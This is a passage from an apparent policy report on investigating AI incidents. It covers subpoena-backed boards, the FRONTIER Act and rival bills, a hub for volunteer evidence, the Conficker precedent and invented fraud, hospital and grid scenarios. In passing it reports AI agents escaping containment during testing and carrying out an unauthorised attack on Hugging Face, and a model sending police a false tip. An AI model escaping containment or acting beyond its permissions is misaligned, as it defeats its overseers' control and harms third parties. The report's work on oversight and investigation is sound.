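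A new board might also duplicate other inquiries. Police, a state attorney general, a foreign regulator and several congressional committees could all ask a company for the same records. Arnold and Llerena suggest giving one agency priority. In aviation, the FBI takes over when the US attorney general concludes that a crash was probably deliberate. That decision would be harder with AI incidents, because misuse and accident can look the same at first, as they did to Hugging Face. An AI board should therefore be able to copy and preserve evidence even while the police are in charge.

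The industry could capture the board, especially if the board copied the NTSB and let companies join its inquiries. OpenAI's engineers would know far more about their own systems than most government staff, and could steer them towards an explanation that suited OpenAI. But other parties would have different interests. Hugging Face, for instance, would have good reason to challenge a claim that OpenAI had responded promptly. The board could also reduce the risk by keeping companies out of the final analysis and publishing as much of the evidence as possible.

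The objection that there aren't enough experts is harder to answer, since even METR struggles to recruit them. A board could hire METR's staff for particular cases, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, but the doubts about their ties to the companies would then extend to the board. A board that started with a long list of cases would probably investigate them badly, even if it used AI specialists only for the model experiments.

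Companies might also become less candid. Staff who expect a subpoena may put less in writing, and a company may delete its transcripts sooner. A legal duty to keep records would reduce some of this, as would limits on using the board's findings in court. Aviation also has a confidential system for reporting near misses, which NASA has run since 1976. The aviation regulator normally doesn't punish pilots for accidental violations they report to NASA within ten days. An AI version would be most useful for employees who see something worrying that their company hasn't reported.

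Some loss of candour may be worth accepting, because a board with subpoena power could ask the questions that the August agreement with OpenAI ruled out.

### How governments responded to the 2026 incidents

US senators requested information by letter. On 9 September, Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI seven questions and asked for answers by 24 September. He asked for a list of every incident in which the company's agents had escaped containment and engaged in unauthorised activities, and of every website the agents had used to coordinate. He also asked why OpenAI had limited the period that METR and Redwood could examine, whether it had refused them anything, when its Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether anyone had rejected the committee's recommendations.

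Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, went further and planned an investigation by a Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions about the attack and the company's response. Hawley called the test and OpenAI's reported failure to act when it discovered the incident "reckless".

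A letter from a member of Congress doesn't force a company to answer, and a careful company can reveal very little, as OpenAI did in its footnote to Representative Casar. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas and get executives to answer questions under oath at public hearings. But it has few staff who could test a model's behaviour, and its members may lose interest or leave office after losing an election.

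Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a closed briefing for fellow lawmakers in mid-September. LaCasse lists the planned speakers as the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The briefing would let lawmakers question someone who had read the transcripts, but it gave them no way to get new evidence from OpenAI.

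House Democrats were preparing to set up a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won the November elections. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to the idea, but LaCasse warned that Democrats on committees that already oversee AI might resist it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the Democrats will take control in January 2027. They will then be able to create the committee if they still want it.

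State attorneys general can act faster than Congress. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and Arnold and Llerena wrote that several others had shown interest. Attorneys general can uncover a lot of evidence, but they are looking for violations of state law. A case may also end in a settlement that leaves most of the evidence private.

### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

The FRONTIER Act came closest of any bill in 2026 to a national reporting system. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led it in the House. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) dates its introduction to 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The House sent it to two committees.

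The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as printed in July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports. A developer would have 72 hours to report once it had good reason to believe that a critical safety incident had occurred. Any loss of control over a frontier model would count, even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could dispute whether an incident qualified.

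The Under Secretary would have to review each developer's report, but the public would get only a yearly account of incidents that combines the details and removes names. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes all nine sections of the July bill and mentions no power to investigate an incident.

The bill's provisions for checking developers' safety plans are much more extensive. The largest developers would each have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which would assess whether the company's plans and safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months. The organisation would be entitled to access staff, systems and unredacted records. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

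Those are strong powers, but verifying a safety plan is a kind of audit, and an incident can have a cause that the plan doesn't cover. A verifier visiting OpenAI in June could have approved its written procedures without noticing that ExploitGym contained tasks the agents couldn't complete as instructed.

The same organisation would also be a poor choice to investigate an incident afterwards. Under the July text, a verifier can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. It would therefore have a strong interest in finding that the incident was unforeseeable. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) notes that the bill exempts the verifier's reports from freedom-of-information requests, which would make them hard for outsiders to obtain.

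The bill moved slowly. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to work on the bill in September and to add rules on containing models because of the Hugging Face attack. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached the full House by 17 September.

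Senators tried to negotiate their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A narrower House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (LegiScan, 2026), covers only incident reporting and was introduced in June with a single Republican sponsor.

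Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. The July version would have overridden the reporting laws in California and New York, but the revised one leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version, although he and Trahan were still talking. A rival bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Another rival, the SAFE AI Act, is a draft with supporters in both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them.

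All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of models, and let the government block dangerous ones. If a model passed its evaluation and then caused an accident, the regulator's judgement might be part of the cause, which is a good reason to have a separate board investigate. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could still help such a board by preserving evidence on the day of an incident. They would not be in place soon, because most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

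## How the different investigators could work together

Even an investigation board with subpoena power would depend on other people to notice incidents and save the early evidence. A sensible division of labour would give each group the work it already does best:

1. Volunteers search public websites for traces and save copies.
2. A hub, run much like a CERT, receives reports from anyone, compares them and contacts the people affected.
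3. A technical team goes to the developer or the victim, with permission, to read transcripts and rerun the model.
4. A board compels whatever the team asked for and did not get.

The most obvious gap in the German wiki case was the lack of a hub. Reuters asked OpenAI whether it was contacting the owners of affected sites, and OpenAI did not give a direct answer.

The hub should accept a report before anyone knows what kind of incident it is. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. This excludes events in which a hostile outsider directed the agent. The distinction is useful for analysis, but someone reporting a strange event can rarely make it. As AI Investigations points out,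 the investigation usually has to find out what type of incident occurred.

### What each group passes on

The labels in the last column are those of the Traffic Light Protocol, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone).

| Handover | What to pass on | Form | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers to hub | Saved pages and the reasons for linking them | Files with addresses, times and hashes | Clear for public pages, red for passwords and private names |
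| Hub to people affected | What happened and which records to save | Short message with times and addresses to look for | Amber |
| Hub to developers | Samples of the agents' text and a request to search transcripts | Standard form with a reply date | Amber, without victims' names unless they agree |
| Hub to technical team | Victims' logs, developers' replies and open questions | Indexed folder with a chain of custody | Red |
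| Technical team to board | What it saw, and what it asked for and did not get | Signed statement with hashes | Red until the board publishes |
| Board to everyone | Findings and the evidence it can release | Public report with data | Clear |

A normal confidentiality agreement could stop the team from telling the board what a company had refused, so the access agreement should expressly allow the team to share this at the handover.

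Companies will also worry about who else might read their reports. Hoefer notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful for suing the company as for preventing the next accident. The hub should therefore ask developers only for what it needs to warn people, and leave questions about management to the technical team and the board.

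A hub can't shorten every delay. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A hub could have helped sooner only if the police had found the tip odd enough to report.

### The Conficker Working Group

Volunteers, companies and officials have shared this kind of work before, in response to Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008. Each infected machine used a formula to generate a list of 250 internet domains a day, which it checked for new instructions. The worm's author had to control only one of those domains to send orders.

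Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, formed a group to register or block the domains first. A later version of the worm generated 50,000 domains a day, and the group had less than three weeks to arrange with more than 100 countries to block them.

*Conficker Working Group* (2011), a Rendon Group report funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, is close to the working group's own account, because it draws on interviews with 15 members, who also reviewed a draft. Nearly all of them thought they had kept the worm's author from using the infected machines for a major attack. That is hard to verify, because nobody knew what the worm's author intended. The members also praised the group's informal structure, which let competitors cooperate, and the decision to keep shared data at a neutral university, Georgia Tech.

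The members were frank about what failed:

- At least five million computers were still infected, and nobody had identified the author.
- In March 2009 the group missed three domains, mainly through human error, and infected machines downloaded a newer version of the worm.
- Volunteers with full-time jobs burned out, and nobody could order them to finish a task.
- Staff of US-CERT, the government's response team, joined the mailing list only in mid-March, four months after the worm appeared.
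- Most members who discussed it said that information went to the government but little came back.

Officials also repeated the group's research in classified briefings without crediting it. This annoyed the researchers and risked making one hasty finding look like two independent findings.

The members recommended hiring two or three people to track tasks. None wanted a permanent organisation to manage every threat, because they expected the next threat to be different. They preferred temporary groups that could use shared mailing lists, data storage and contacts. An AI hub could work this way, with a few permanent staff and a new group for each case.

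Conficker is a weaker precedent for dealing with a reluctant developer. Microsoft knew the most about Windows, and it helped the investigators because it wanted the worm stopped. After an AI incident, the company that knows the most about the system may also be responsible for the incident.

### A fraud campaign with no developer to ask

Suppose criminals use an open-weight model to write to pensioners in three countries, posing as their banks. Volunteers notice the same odd phrases on 60 fake banking sites and send copies to the hub. The hub warns the banks and asks the hosting companies to save each site's files before taking it down. A settings file on one site contains the model's name.

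With a commercial model, the hub would now ask the developer to search its records. But these criminals run the model on rented machines, so its developer has no transcripts to search and can't switch the model off.

In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France a similar problem. The officials played cabinet ministers and first had to deal with criminals exploiting a model their own government had backed. Then an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and they lost the leverage they had over a single developer.

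The technical team can download the model and test how readily it writes such messages without anyone's permission. This would show how easy the fraud was, but not who committed it. The company that rented out the machines knows who paid, but it won't hand over a customer's records voluntarily. The police can use a warrant to seek those records, and they can trace the money. If the company is in a country that won't cooperate, they may get no further than the technical team did.

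### An agent that damages a hospital's records

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to remove duplicate patient records, and the agent merges the files of two people with similar names. A doctor then gives one of them a drug they are allergic to. Volunteers can't help, because the evidence is private medical data. But the hub asks other hospitals with the same product to check their records, and two find similar errors and turn the agent off.

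The cause could lie with the hospital, the company that sold the agent or the developer of the underlying model. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a report on a meeting of experts in December 2025, explains that contracts typically keep such parties from seeing one another's data. Each can then plausibly say the fault began elsewhere. A technical team could ask all three for access at the same time and rerun the agent on invented patients.

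By then, the hospital may have restored its records from a backup and lost the agent's changes. In October, Hengesbaugh (2026) wrote in *Thought for the week* that few organisations had updated their response plans for AI incidents.

The inquiry stalls if the seller refuses to show its logs. In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body could take over, because it has legal power to demand information and investigates without assigning blame. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026) shows that it has also considered AI policy. But if the developer had agreed not to store the hospital's data, no legal power could recover the transcripts.

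### A power cut blamed on a rival's AI

Suppose 400,000 homes lose power, and two days later a minister blames an AI system built in a rival country. Volunteers can save the minister's statements and use public grid data to work out when the power failed, but they can't see the control room's logs. The national CERT probably can, but it belongs to the government making the accusation. If it finds a malicious program, it should send copies to teams in countries with no stake in the dispute.

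The technical team should first check whether anyone attacked the grid. After Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, many people suspected a cyberattack, but the Spanish government concluded in June that excessive voltage had caused the blackout.

Even a team with permission to visit may not see everything. After hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, an American government team travelled there to help. It interviewed staff at six organisations but could not independently review the technical evidence.

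In the invented case, the team may well establish how the grid failed. But it gets stuck investigating the rival's AI, because the accusing government keeps its intelligence secret and the foreign developer ignores the board's subpoena. The developer could invite outsiders to search its transcripts, but many people would suspect its government of interfering. An international body like the one RAND proposed could examine both sides' evidence, but nobody has created one. Without one, the investigators should publish the cause of the power cut and say that they don't know who was behind it.

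### Preparedness and the exercises of 2026

The December 2025 meeting was a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference that met in London that year. Thirty-six experts from 12 countries attended. According to The Future Society, the meeting's conclusions had notable support, but not everyone agreed with them.

The experts thought much of the capacity to respond existed only in plans, and many organisations had never tested theirs or checked that their contacts would answer. Investigators often couldn't tell which AI system was involved in an incident, how someone had modified it or where else it was in use. The best technical experts often worked at government AI safety institutes, which can't enforce anything and rely on companies for voluntary access. Regulators could enforce rules but lacked the technical expertise. The report recommends formal links between the two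 that would preserve the institutes' access.

It also recommends a trusted intermediary that would collect sensitive reports from companies and governments and share them without names. This resembles the hub, but it would help a wiki owner only if it also took reports from the public.

Shamir and colleagues found some of the same gaps in their exercises, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was.

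American agencies have done related work. CISA ran two earlier exercises with companies and foreign partners. Its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes them as a way to find opportunities to share information. NIST, the US standards agency, held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities as future work.

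These events dealt mostly with decisions and coordination. Investigators also need to practise handing over evidence, and the German wiki data would be good material for this. Organisers could give volunteers part of the data, have the hub contact people playing site owners, and give the technical team invented transcripts with a tenth of them missing. They could then see whether the team noticed the gap before writing its findings, and whether the board knew what to demand.

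### What can start without a new law

Much of the network needs only agreement and a modest budget:

- **Contact list:** someone at each large developer, cloud company and national CERT who will answer within a day. The hub should test the list regularly.
- **Evidence format:** a standard form for saved pages and logs. AI Investigations has a template that separates observations from inferences, but says that no standard exists for preserving an agent's session.
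- **Access terms:** a model contract that settles redactions, deadlines and what the technical team may tell a board.
- **Training:** practice on published cases, including what to do on finding a working password.

Developers can also act on the federal guidance now. NIST, NSA and CISA advise them to run drills, work with outside evaluators and set up a way for affected third parties to report incidents.

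Governments need new laws mainly to deal with companies that refuse to cooperate. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 think-tank brief, calls for mandatory independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace agents. A company could agree to all of this voluntarily, but one with something to hide probably wouldn't. According to GovAI, California officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

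The US government has started building parts of the network. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. This process would help officials more than volunteers unless the government also shares information with them. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties proposed such a board in November. To do the fourth job in the division of labour, the board would need the subpoena power that the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked.

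### Whether a network would hold volunteers back

Volunteers have good reason to be wary of a hub. The wiki researchers published soon after finding the posts, without asking anyone's permission. A hub that wanted to stay on good terms with developers might have asked the researchers to wait, and CERT/CC's normal limit of 45 days would have pushed publication into October. Even the informal Conficker group debated what members could publish and asked for part of one research paper to be removed.

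The best protection would be for volunteers to send the hub copies of their evidence and keep the right to publish it whenever they liked, except for working passwords, private people's details and anything the hub had told them in confidence. Joining would be optional, and the hub would not pay volunteers for particular findings. The hub could ask volunteers to delay publication briefly to protect a victim, but could not require it.

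Some of the drawbacks would remain. A volunteer who accepts confidential information from the hub can't show it to readers, and may hesitate to criticise the people who provided it. Volunteers who want to avoid this could send the hub their findings and accept nothing in return. They would lose access to private confirmation, which the Swarm traces team got from Hugging Face, but only after waiting four days.
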